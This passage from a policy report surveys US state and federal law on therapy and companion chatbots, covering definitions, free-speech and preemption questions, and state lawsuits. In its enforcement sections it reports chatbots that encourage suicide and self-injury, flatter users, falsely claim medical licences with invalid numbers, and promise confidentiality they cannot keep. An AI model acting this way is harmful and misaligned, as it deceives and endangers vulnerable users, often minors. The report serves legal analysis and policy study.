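Supporters and critics of Nevada's law have both concentrated on products built for therapy. NASW Nevada's *AI regulation in Nevada*, a guide from the state's association of social workers, gives as examples chatbots posing as therapists and apps that offer diagnoses or treatment plans. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* calls the restrictions "sweeping" and objects that they could deny residents a safe and effective treatment. That objection applies most to purpose-built products,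 which Nevada clearly bars, and much less to ChatGPT, which Nevadans can probably keep using for the same problems.

California's legislative analysts had trouble classifying general-purpose chatbots. In its analysis of SB 903, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection divides chatbots into "entertainment" and "therapy" products. It describes the Raines' lawsuit over ChatGPT under entertainment, although ChatGPT fits neither category.

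### Virginia's proposal to regulate design features

JCOTS would stop sorting chatbots into these categories because it traces the risks to technology and design features that companion and general-purpose chatbots share. Developers of general-purpose chatbots also train them to have appealing personalities. In a six-month study that JCOTS describes, participants often started using a chatbot for a task and drifted into more intimate use, and some became dependent on it. A law that classified chatbots by their original purpose would not account for that change.

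Virginia's legislature considered both approaches in 2026. HB 635 defined companion chatbots narrowly, using the same three features as New York's definition. SB 796 covered systems that accept open-ended input, generate new responses and keep track of a conversation over several turns, a description that fits ChatGPT well.

JCOTS recommends a definition that includes all AI chatbots. It would replace exemptions for particular uses, such as customer service, with exemptions that companies have to earn. A company could qualify by showing through a risk assessment that its safeguards work. It could instead qualify by limiting the product, for example by preventing people from using it for more than three hours continuously or from resuming old conversations with the chatbot's memory intact.

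Companies without an exemption would have to offer a default chatbot that flatters users less, avoids presenting itself as a person and has no romantic or sexual conversations. An adult could switch to a more intimate version after creating an account. Every user would get a break reminder every two hours and an easy way to leave a conversation.

Under these rules, the hopeless 15-year-old could still receive the breathing exercise, and nobody would have to decide whether it was therapy. The law would instead apply to the chatbot's other behavior, such as whether it agrees that nothing will get better or tries to keep her talking after midnight. JCOTS would keep one part of the therapy laws, a ban on presenting a chatbot as a licensed professional or provider of licensed services.

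The commission's own evidence shows that the categories still have some use. In the 2025 test in which researchers posed as adolescents in crisis, general-purpose chatbots recognised the need for clinical help in 90% of cases and companion chatbots in 40%. All the general-purpose chatbots had explicit policies on self-harm content, compared with 46.7% of the companions. A regulator with a small staff could reasonably inspect companion apps first. These figures don't justify leaving ChatGPT out of the law, because a chatbot that fails less often can still harm more people if it has far more users.

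### The burden on harmless uses

A definition that covers every chatbot includes those that help people with algebra or tax forms. JCOTS lists homework and practising conversation among the benefits that users report. Under such a definition, a programmer who works with an AI assistant all day would get several reminders to take a break, and the assistant's maker would have to assess the emotional risks of a debugging tool.

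Under the proposed exemptions, a museum's guide could qualify if the museum made it retain no information about visitors. A coding assistant has to retain information about the project and may run for eight hours, so its maker would have to prove that its safeguards work, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. SB 796 addressed this by covering only operators with at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide, but that threshold would also have exempted small companion apps.

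Connecticut reduced the burden of its law with a long list of exclusions, including curriculum-based teaching tools and narrow, task-specific products. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the law leaves other important terms undefined, such as "inappropriate emotional dependence". If an AI tutor is too open-ended for the teaching exclusion, its maker might worry about it encouraging a discouraged student to come back tomorrow.

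How much a broad definition burdens users depends largely on the duties attached to it. A state can require almost every chatbot to have a crisis protocol without much disruption, because the protocol would rarely interrupt someone doing algebra. A ban for minors would also stop them from using the chatbot for algebra. Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he feared it could become such a ban, even though, as DLA Piper notes, its definition was much narrower than the one in Connecticut's stricter bill.

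JCOTS's proposals fall between a crisis protocol and a ban, since most of them set defaults that an adult could change. Many adults already have an account and would hardly notice the account requirement, but it could deter people who confide in a chatbot because they can stay anonymous.

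## Whether states have the power to pass these laws

States have strong grounds for passing these laws because they don't need permission from Congress to protect their residents' health, and the Supreme Court upheld the licensing of doctors in 1889. But the US Constitution limits their power. The First Amendment forbids states to abridge freedom of speech, and chatbots give advice in words. Valid federal law also overrides conflicting state law, a rule called preemption.

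Congress can't authorize states to enforce a law that a court has found to violate the First Amendment. Congress can also make a state law unenforceable by preempting it, even if the law restricts nobody's speech.

### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

A company that challenges one of these laws on free speech grounds must first show that the law restricts someone's speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway considered whether a chatbot's replies are speech in Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies over her son's death. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the replies and asked her to dismiss the suit, which she mostly refused to do. She wrote that she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the replies were speech, since the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

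The judge in Garcia v. Character Technologies treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but she left open whether the chatbot's output is speech. Some headlines wrongly stated that she had found the chatbot to be a product and not speech. The case then settled, so no appeals court will review her ruling, and it doesn't bind other judges.

The First Amendment protects books, films and video games. A company shapes its chatbot's replies somewhat as a studio shapes a game, by training the model to produce some kinds of reply and avoid others. But nobody at the company chooses, or even sees, a particular reply. In Moody v. NetChoice, a 2024 case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly asked whether a platform that relies on an AI model to determine which posts are hateful is still expressing a human choice.

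If a company argues that a chatbot's replies are its own speech because it chose the words, it will also find it harder to deny responsibility when those words encourage a suicide.

Users have rights too, and these may matter more. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold communist publications from abroad until the addressee asked for them. The Court relied on the readers' rights, not on any right of the foreign publishers. Conway similarly allowed Character Technologies to raise its users' rights. An Illinois resident who wants an AI therapist could therefore claim a right to hear its advice, even if a court decided that neither the software nor its maker had expressed anything.

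### Whether licensing therapy regulates speech

When a law affects speech, the result depends mostly on how strictly a court examines it. A rule about conduct needs only a rational purpose. If a rule singles out speech for its subject or viewpoint, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The state must prove that it has a compelling interest and that the rule restricts no more speech than necessary. Intermediate scrutiny lies between these tests and requires an important interest and a reasonably close fit between the rule and that interest.

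States have long argued that therapy is treatment, like surgery, that happens to be carried out by talking. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), a case about pregnancy centres that oppose abortion. California had required licensed centres to post a notice about the state's free and low-cost services, including abortion, and unlicensed centres to disclose that they had no licence. The Court ruled 5–4 against both requirements.

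The majority in NIFLA refused to give "professional speech" weaker protection as a category. But courts still review state rules more leniently if they require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services, or if they regulate professional conduct and only incidentally affect speech. For example, a state can still require a surgeon to explain an operation's risks.

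Lower courts then disagreed about personal advice. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld Florida's licensing rules against a health coach who sold dietary advice without a licence, reasoning that the rules governed her occupation and affected her speech only incidentally. In 2024 another appeals court ruled for a Texas vet who had advised pet owners by email without examining their animals. The court concluded that Texas was punishing him for what he communicated.

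### What Chiles v. Salazar changed

Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado who offers faith-based talk therapy, challenged a state law forbidding counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Two lower courts ruled against her without applying strict scrutiny, but the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in her favour on 31 March 2026, according to the Free Speech Center's *Chiles v. Salazar*.

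Colorado's law let counsellors offer acceptance and support but not help a client who wanted to change. The majority reasoned that the state favoured one side of a debate when it applied this law to Chiles's conversations (Caselaw Logger's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026)). A law that regulates talk therapy by the counsellor's viewpoint must therefore pass strict scrutiny (Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026)). The justices sent the case back to the lower courts to review it as a free speech dispute, the Washington Examiner reported.

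Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter in *Chiles v. Salazar*, warned that the ruling could undermine states' authority to regulate medical care, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court's Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026). A critic writing for the Oxford Human Rights Hub argued that the Court had never before used the First Amendment to impose strict scrutiny on a state's power to protect children from harmful therapy. But the majority called the question before it "a narrow one", according to Mauler and Osorio's *What SCOTUS Ruled About Conversion Therapy in Chiles v. Salazar* (2026).

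Chiles makes it hard for Illinois to argue that talk therapy isn't speech. But Illinois bars AI therapy regardless of what the chatbot advises, and it lets licensed humans give the same advice. The state can therefore argue that it is regulating who may practise, not which opinions they may express. The therapist in Chiles had a licence, so the Court didn't have to decide whether states can require one.

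A company could reply that the Illinois act still depends on content, because an official would have to read a conversation to tell whether it was therapy. If a court accepted this and applied strict scrutiny, Illinois would have to explain why milder rules wouldn't protect clients. The company could cite the crisis protocols in New York and California and Utah's conditions for therapy chatbots as examples of such rules. It could also argue that Illinois can't consider therapeutic talk from a machine very dangerous if the act doesn't cover ChatGPT, which it probably doesn't.

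California lost on similar grounds in 2011, when the Supreme Court struck down its ban on selling violent video games to children. The state had left other violent entertainment on sale, and its studies showed a correlation with aggression but did not prove that the games caused it. The evidence on chatbots does not yet prove causation either. Illinois therefore has a poor defence under strict scrutiny, though it has a good one if a court treats its act as an ordinary licensing law.

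Laws about what companies claim are much more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising, so Tennessee can stop a company from advertising its chatbot as a qualified psychologist. A character that calls itself a psychologist within a story is a harder case. An actor can play a doctor on television without a medical licence, so the state would need to show that users were likely to believe the character's claim.

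Some rules that look milder than a ban may be more vulnerable to a challenge under Chiles. Connecticut requires operators to take measures to stop companion chatbots from discouraging minors from seeking help, but allows the chatbots to encourage them to seek it. A court could find that this favors one viewpoint. In 2014 Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down a criminal law's bans on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld its ban on assisting it. Connecticut could answer that it is regulating a commercial product for children, not punishing a person for an opinion, which seems a stronger position than Minnesota's.

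### Notices, time limits and age checks

Companion laws also require companies to make disclosures, and the First Amendment limits compelled speech. "You are talking to an AI" is short and factual, so it should fit the exception in NIFLA for factual disclosures. But that exception has limits. California's notice for unlicensed pregnancy centres was factual too, but the Court found that the state had identified only a hypothetical problem and that the notice was too burdensome, since a centre might have to print 29 words in as many as 13 languages on an advertisement.

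New York's initial notice to users is easy to defend because some people mistake chatbots for humans. The reminder every three hours is harder to defend if the user already knows they are talking to a chatbot. A referral to a crisis line has a clearer purpose than the reminder, since a person who has just mentioned suicide may need the number.

Suits against social media laws are the closest guide to how judges might treat the other duties. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, brought many of them. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado requirement that platforms tell minors about the health effects of social media (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025)). He found that it probably couldn't pass strict scrutiny, according to Mealey's' *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law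 Dispute* (2025). NetChoice (2026) has since cited Chiles in its suit against Minnesota over mental health warnings on social media. These cases threaten health warnings more than they threaten the notices in companion laws, because scientists dispute whether social media damages health, whereas the notices state the undisputed fact that a chatbot is an AI.

California's time limits for children look more vulnerable. In February 2026, a federal court in Virginia blocked a law that imposed daily time limits on minors' use of social media (DLA Piper, *Virginia's Social Media Time-Limit Law for Minors Blocked*, 2026). Virginia's law let parents change the limit, as California's does. California could argue that a simulated friend, unlike social media, isn't a forum where children speak to one another.

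Courts disagree on whether rules about design restrict speech. A federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against platform features that companies know can cause harm (Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025)). But the federal appeals court for the western states found that NetChoice had not shown that algorithmic social media feeds are protected expression, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*. The disagreement matters for JCOTS's proposal to target design features instead of content. A state can limit push notifications without restricting what a chatbot says, but a limit on flattery restricts content as well as design because flattery consists of words.

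If a company asks a court to strike down a whole law, the court must also, under Moody, work out everything the law covers, then weigh its unconstitutional applications against its constitutional ones. The companion laws' vague definitions make that difficult, so a company may find it easier to challenge one rule as it applies to one product.

Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton, decided in June 2025, is the leading case on age checks. The Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law that requires a website to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that states may keep such material from children and that checking adults' ages burdens their rights only incidentally.

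Paxton gives good support to Georgia's age-assurance rule, which concerns sexually explicit content. It gives much less support to checking everyone's age before they can discuss grief or panic, because children have a right to talk about those things. The GUARD Act's original requirement to verify every chatbot user would therefore be harder to defend than the Texas law. Adults would also have more to lose if they had to identify themselves before admitting to suicidal thoughts.

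### What the president can do about state laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Its stated policy is to sustain US dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework, and it provides for action against the "most onerous and excessive" state laws until Congress adopts one (White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*).

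An executive order instructs federal agencies but can't repeal a state statute, so a company that ignores a state law because of the order can still face a penalty. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) advised companies that state AI laws remained enforceable unless a court or Congress acted.

The order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force is to argue that these laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful, according to Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions*. Neither of the first two arguments looks strong against chatbot laws. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined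 pigs, although nearly all the producers affected were in other states. Like that ban, chatbot laws treat in-state and out-of-state companies the same way. Congress has also passed no chatbot statute that the state laws could conflict with.

The administration has other ways to pressure states. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant programme. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly preempts laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the agency adopts the statement, a judge would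 have to decide whether a conflict exists.

The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, which is a general AI law rather than a therapy or companion law. Broadband Breakfast reports that Colorado replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled, with a milder law based on notices. So a state may give up a law it could have defended in court.

The order's instructions for drafting a federal statute make an exception for "child safety protections". This exception does not clearly stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, although ZwillGen described it as an explicit exemption from the preemption effort.

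JCOTS found that sixteen states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, and several of them concentrated on minors because of the order's exception for child safety. New York's October law on companion chatbots and minors fits the exception easily, but Illinois's ban on AI therapy for adults does not. The order therefore gives states a political reason to protect children first, whatever the evidence shows about adults.

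### The bills in Congress

Congress, unlike the president, can displace state laws by passing a statute. In 2025 the House approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 attorneys general from both parties objected, and the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025) describes the vote as background to the executive order.

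The *SAFE BOTs Act*, which Representative Erin Houchin introduced in Congress in December 2025, would have set national rules for chatbots used by minors and barred states from enforcing any law that "covers a matter described" in those rules. The rules would have prohibited a chatbot from telling a minor that it was a licensed professional, and required its provider to disclose that it was an AI, show crisis resources when the minor raised suicide, and suggest a break after three continuous hours.

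That clause could have removed much of what New York and California require for minors. Companies could have argued that it also overrode the same notices for adults. Illinois's central ban would probably have survived, because the bill did not address who may provide therapy.

The House later folded the bill into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act. The committee's March 2026 version still preempted state laws on similar subjects. Frank Pallone, the committee's leading Democrat, called it "a giant gift" to large technology companies (Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026)). He and the Republican chair, Brett Guthrie, then agreed on a new text, which the House passed on 29 June by 267–117. The House used a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, which the bill cleared by 11 votes.

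The new text, as Congress printed it for the vote, preempts state laws only to the extent that they conflict with the act, and lets states give minors "greater protection". It also preserves state contract, tort and product liability law. Pallone called the act "a floor, not the ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Under this text, California and Connecticut could keep their stricter rules for children. New York's notices to adults would probably survive too, because a federal duty to minors doesn't conflict with them.

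The chatbot rules themselves changed less. According to *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* (Bernard, 2026), one important difference is that providers now have duties if they "should have known" that a user was a minor. The earlier version required actual knowledge or wilful disregard. The act doesn't require age verification for chatbots, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation expects companies to check ages anyway to avoid liability. The act orders a four-year federal study of chatbots' risks and benefits for minors' mental health.

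Senators Maria Cantwell and Richard Blumenthal, both Democrats, opposed any preemption. Cantwell said the House language would have blocked landmark California cases against social media companies, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). The clause preserving tort and product liability law seems to address most of that objection, though a company might still argue to a jury that it was careful enough because it followed the federal rules.

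The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, objected to the act for another reason. It argued that the government may pursue people who misuse a means of communication but may not redesign it. Congress must obey the First Amendment too, so a national standard wouldn't end the free speech dispute. But the act forbids officials from enforcing it based on viewpoint, which would help defend it under Chiles.

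On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The wider package would make AI companies offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use of chatbots (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). The House and Senate still disagreed over whether technology companies should have a legal duty of care towards minors.

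Other proposals overlap with these. The *SAFE KIDS Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a Senate bill, would require independent audits and ban advertising targeted at children. The *Conversational AI Services Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human or simulating emotional dependence with a minor.

In June 2026 the White House offered to support national laws on children's online safety if Congress also blocked state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026). Children and Screens' *Policy Update July 2026* (2026) reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had led the effort to remove the 2025 moratorium, was negotiating such a package.

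Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took a narrower approach. Their June draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026)). The resulting FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It would still allow state protections for minors and state rules for businesses that deploy AI. OpenAI both develops ChatGPT's model and offers the chatbot to the public, so a court might have to decide whether a state was regulating it as a developer or as a deployer.

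| Proposal | What would happen to state laws | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | States could not enforce their AI laws | Senate removed it in 2025 |
| SAFE BOTs Act, as introduced | States could not regulate the matters it covers | House passed a revised version within the KIDS Act |
| KIDS Act | Conflicting laws would fall; stronger protection for minors would stay | Passed the House in June 2026 |
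| FRONTIER Act | States could not add certain duties for developers; protections for minors would stay | Sponsors were revising it in November 2026 |
| White House offer | Congress would block state AI laws in return for national online safety laws | Under negotiation in summer 2026 |

Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). The Record's *House passes kids online safety bill* reported that most Republicans favour preempting state AI laws and Democrats do not. A broad federal ban on state laws therefore now looks less likely. In November Trahan called for her own bill to leave in place state laws that are more protective.

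### One national standard or fifty

The administration argues that companies can't innovate under 50 conflicting sets of rules and that the United States needs a single standard to win the AI race. Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval* called preemption a major priority for Silicon Valley. A company that sells the same chatbot everywhere may have to follow the strictest state's rules nationwide or build separate versions. A large company can pay lawyers to track a dozen laws on companion chatbots, but a start-up with five employees may give up.

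The twelve companion laws share the same core duties, so an operator can often satisfy several states by following the strictest law. The therapy laws conflict more seriously. Utah permits a product that Illinois forbids, so its maker has to keep it out of Illinois. Human therapists face similar limits on practicing across state lines, which states have eased for psychologists through an interstate compact.

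State officials of both parties, including the Virginia Democrat Michelle Maldonado, reply that Congress has left them to deal with the harm. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, argued in December 2025 that an executive order can't preempt state legislation. He said Congress could in theory, but it had offered no coherent rules and had only tried to impose a ten-year ban on state action.

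DeSantis's objection is persuasive against a moratorium, which would remove protections without replacing them, and weaker against a federal law with real safeguards. But the KIDS Act's chatbot rules protect only minors and do not regulate the practice of therapy. If Congress made those rules the only ones in the country, adults would lose the crisis protocols that New York and California now require.

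A federal minimum avoids that loss, but companies would still have to follow different state laws, and courts would have to decide which laws protect people more. That comparison is easy when one law requires a notice every two hours and another requires one every three. It is much harder for therapy chatbots, because Illinois would argue that its ban protects a depressed 16-year-old better than Utah's conditions do, and Utah could answer that a supervised chatbot protects her better than having no one to talk to.

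## Whether the laws are enforced and change what chatbots do

State officials have sued the makers of Character.AI and ChatGPT since January 2026, but mainly under laws much older than the therapy and companion laws. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reported in July that attorneys general were relying on consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising statutes. News outlets do not appear to have reported any fine under a companion law by early December.

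Nine of the twelve companion chatbot laws take effect only in 2027, so Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska could not use their laws when they sued OpenAI in October 2026. New York's law has applied since November 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul wrote to companion chatbot companies that month to remind them of it.

Enforcement also depends on who is responsible for it. The department that licenses therapists enforces Illinois's therapy law, a consumer protection agency enforces Utah's law, and attorneys general enforce the laws in New York and Connecticut. A licensing department mostly deals with people it has licensed. An attorney general's office is used to investigating large companies, but can pursue only a few at a time. California also lets injured users sue over companion chatbots, but few could prove that a missing notice had injured them.

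### Pennsylvania's case against a chatbot psychiatrist

Pennsylvania's suit against Character Technologies relies on a conversation between a state investigator and a chatbot. The Pennsylvania Department of State filed its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) on 1 May for the State Board of Medicine. According to the petition, the investigator opened a free Character.AI account in Harrisburg, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

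He wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid number. By mid-April, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

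The board argues that the company practised medicine unlawfully by letting a character pose as a licensed doctor. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act lets a court order an unlicensed person to stop practising, and the board does not have to show that anyone was hurt, so the case is much simpler than a family's lawsuit over a death, where the cause is in dispute. But the board must persuade the court that a company practises medicine when its software plays a doctor. The company could answer that its characters are fictional. The state's best reply is that the investigator asked directly about a licence and got a false answer. No ruling had been reported by early December.

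The lawsuit did not quickly stop other companies' chatbots from making such claims. About a month later, a Spotlight PA reporter tested ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots by describing symptoms and asking for a diagnosis. Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when prompted, according to White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*. The reporter sometimes had to write the description that made the character a doctor, and users who do this are less likely to believe the doctor is real. The test also had no earlier results for comparison, so some companies may have improved after the suit.

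A regulator could repeat this test cheaply in California, where since January 2026 AB 489 has barred AI systems from implying that a licensed human is providing care. The state would still have to connect the false claim to the company, but it would not have to prove that software can practise medicine.

### Kentucky's suit and Character.AI's bankruptcy

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) called it the first state action against an AI chatbot. The suit relies on the state's consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to State AG Report's *Kentucky AG Moves to Shut Down Unsafe AI Chats*.

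The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company marketed Character.AI as harmless entertainment although it encouraged suicide, self-injury and isolation. Characters titled "psychologists" and "therapists" allegedly gave minors mental health advice without professional qualifications. The complaint also says the founders knew the risks because they had worked on a similar chatbot at Google, which decided not to release it. According to Horwitz (2026), reporting for Reuters, the state also alleged in October that some characters had advised users to harm or kill themselves.

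The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that several states besides Kentucky, including Illinois, began investigating Character.AI after Megan Garcia's 2024 lawsuit over her son's death, and that they identified potential consumer protection and privacy violations. The states tried to negotiate safety terms with the company but could not reach agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of their court filing, *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company then filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, as its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) records.

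A bankruptcy filing normally halts lawsuits against a company. Federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing public safety and consumer protection laws, so Kentucky and Pennsylvania can still ask for court orders. But they can't simply collect a fine, because any penalty becomes a claim on the company's remaining money, alongside the claims of its other creditors.

The bankruptcy raised another problem because the company planned to sell its users' conversations along with the platform. The conversations came from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). He was one of 42 attorneys general who opposed the sale. Licensed therapists generally have to keep what clients tell them confidential. Jones (2026),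 in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, describes a test by two consumer groups in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised to do the same, saying, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

The states asked the judge to exclude from the sale both sensitive data and the AI models that the company had trained on it. Deleting a conversation doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Jones notes that the Federal Trade Commission has made companies destroy models before, including some that the owners of a weight-loss programme had built with children's data. The bankruptcy court also got a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser on how the sale would affect users.

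On 2 December, Character.ai announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for its platform with a bid of more than $32 million. Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The states had warned in October that the company probably misclassified many minors as adults before it had adequate age checks. If so, the buyer could still receive some children's conversations about their mental health. The judge was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

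Utah's HB 452 bars the supplier of a therapy chatbot from selling what users type. A court would have to decide whether that rule covers a companion platform's "Psychologist" characters, and whether it applies when the whole business is sold.

### The suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging that they violated consumer protection law and harmed children. The case moved to federal court, but a federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, Florida asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing new models.

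Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All eight allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests and allowing harm to minors. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan writes that the attorneys general want to try the cases before local juries instead of seeking a joint settlement. All of the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans.

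Arizona is suing OpenAI under an old consumer law over the same dangers that therapy and companion laws address. The state accuses the company of making false statements about safety and of hiding its use of sycophancy and human-like behaviour to make users dependent. It also alleges that OpenAI unfairly offered "unlicensed, unverified, and often inaccurate" medical, legal and accounting advice. Under that law, Arizona does not have to show that ChatGPT is a companion chatbot or that OpenAI programmed it to give therapy.

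Other states added claims under their own laws. Montana cites its privacy act, which restricts design features that significantly prolong a minor's use of an online service without consent. Arkansas added claims of negligence and defective design, and Iowa is seeking higher penalties for harm to older residents. The suits also cover unrelated matters, such as cybersecurity, so the states could win without a court finding ChatGPT's mental health advice unlawful.

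CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a private lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health.

### Investigations in Texas and Washington

Texas was investigating chatbots that posed as therapists before any of these suits were filed. In August 2025 its attorney general, Ken Paxton, demanded documents from Meta and Character.AI, which he suspected of deceptively marketing chatbots as mental health tools. He said chatbots had impersonated licensed professionals and promised confidentiality, although the companies' terms allowed them to record conversations and use them for advertising. According to the states' bankruptcy filing, Kentucky's was the only attorney general's lawsuit against Character.AI as of October 2026, so Texas had not yet sued the company.

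In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and limit children's use of them. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies can be slow. The commission ordered a similar study of social media companies in December 2020 and published the report in September 2024.

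The commission reportedly sent new demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. These are civil investigative demands, which it uses when it suspects a violation. They cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and appear to be separate from the study of companion chatbots.

| Who acted | Against whom | When | Legal basis | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Meta, Character.AI | August 2025 | Consumer protection law | No suit against Character.AI by October 2026 |
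| Kentucky | Character.AI and its founders | January 2026 | Consumer protection and data privacy laws | New allegations filed in October 2026 |
| Pennsylvania | Character.AI | May 2026 | Medical licensing law | No ruling reported |
| Florida | OpenAI and Sam Altman | June 2026 | Consumer protection law | Returned to state court in September 2026 |
| Eight states | OpenAI | October 2026 | Consumer protection law, with other claims in some states | Recently filed |

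### What the new statutes add

Attorneys general can already sue over sycophancy, false licences and harm to children, but one advantage of new laws is that violations of a specific duty are easier to prove. Kentucky has to show that Character.AI's marketing misled people or that its conduct was unfair, and the company can dispute both for years. In New York, an investigator could open an account, write a message that clearly expresses suicidal thoughts and see whether the chatbot refers her to a crisis service. One failure might not prove that the operator's efforts were unreasonable, but repeated failures would be strong evidence.

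The new laws also apply to whoever runs the chatbot. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to minors in 2025, but the states pointed out in their filing in the bankruptcy case that this limit is voluntary and that a buyer could remove it. Smirks and Pangs has said it will maintain the platform's safety standards. California and New York will require it to have a crisis protocol whether or not it keeps that promise.

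The company expects the sale to close around 31 December, the day before New York's new law on minors, S9051B, takes effect. The law bars twelve kinds of "unsafe" chatbot feature for minors and for any user whose age the operator hasn't checked, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). An operator therefore can't use not knowing that a user was 14 as an excuse. The law covers chatbots that give "ongoing, adaptive responses", whether or not their makers market them as companions. It exempts customer service bots and research tools only if they can't discuss anything else, so ChatGPT would find it much harder to avoid this law than New York's 2025 law.

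Many of the terms the states wanted from Character.AI's buyer already appear in chatbot statutes. The states asked for crisis safeguards, age checks that don't rely only on a typed birthday, and the removal of characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers. States that have put such duties into law can enforce them without the buyer's agreement.

Older laws still apply to conduct that predates the new statutes and to chatbots that a new statute's narrow definition leaves out. But a new statute could weaken the older laws in practice if a company persuades a jury that it acted fairly because it displayed every required notice.

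### What companies changed, and why

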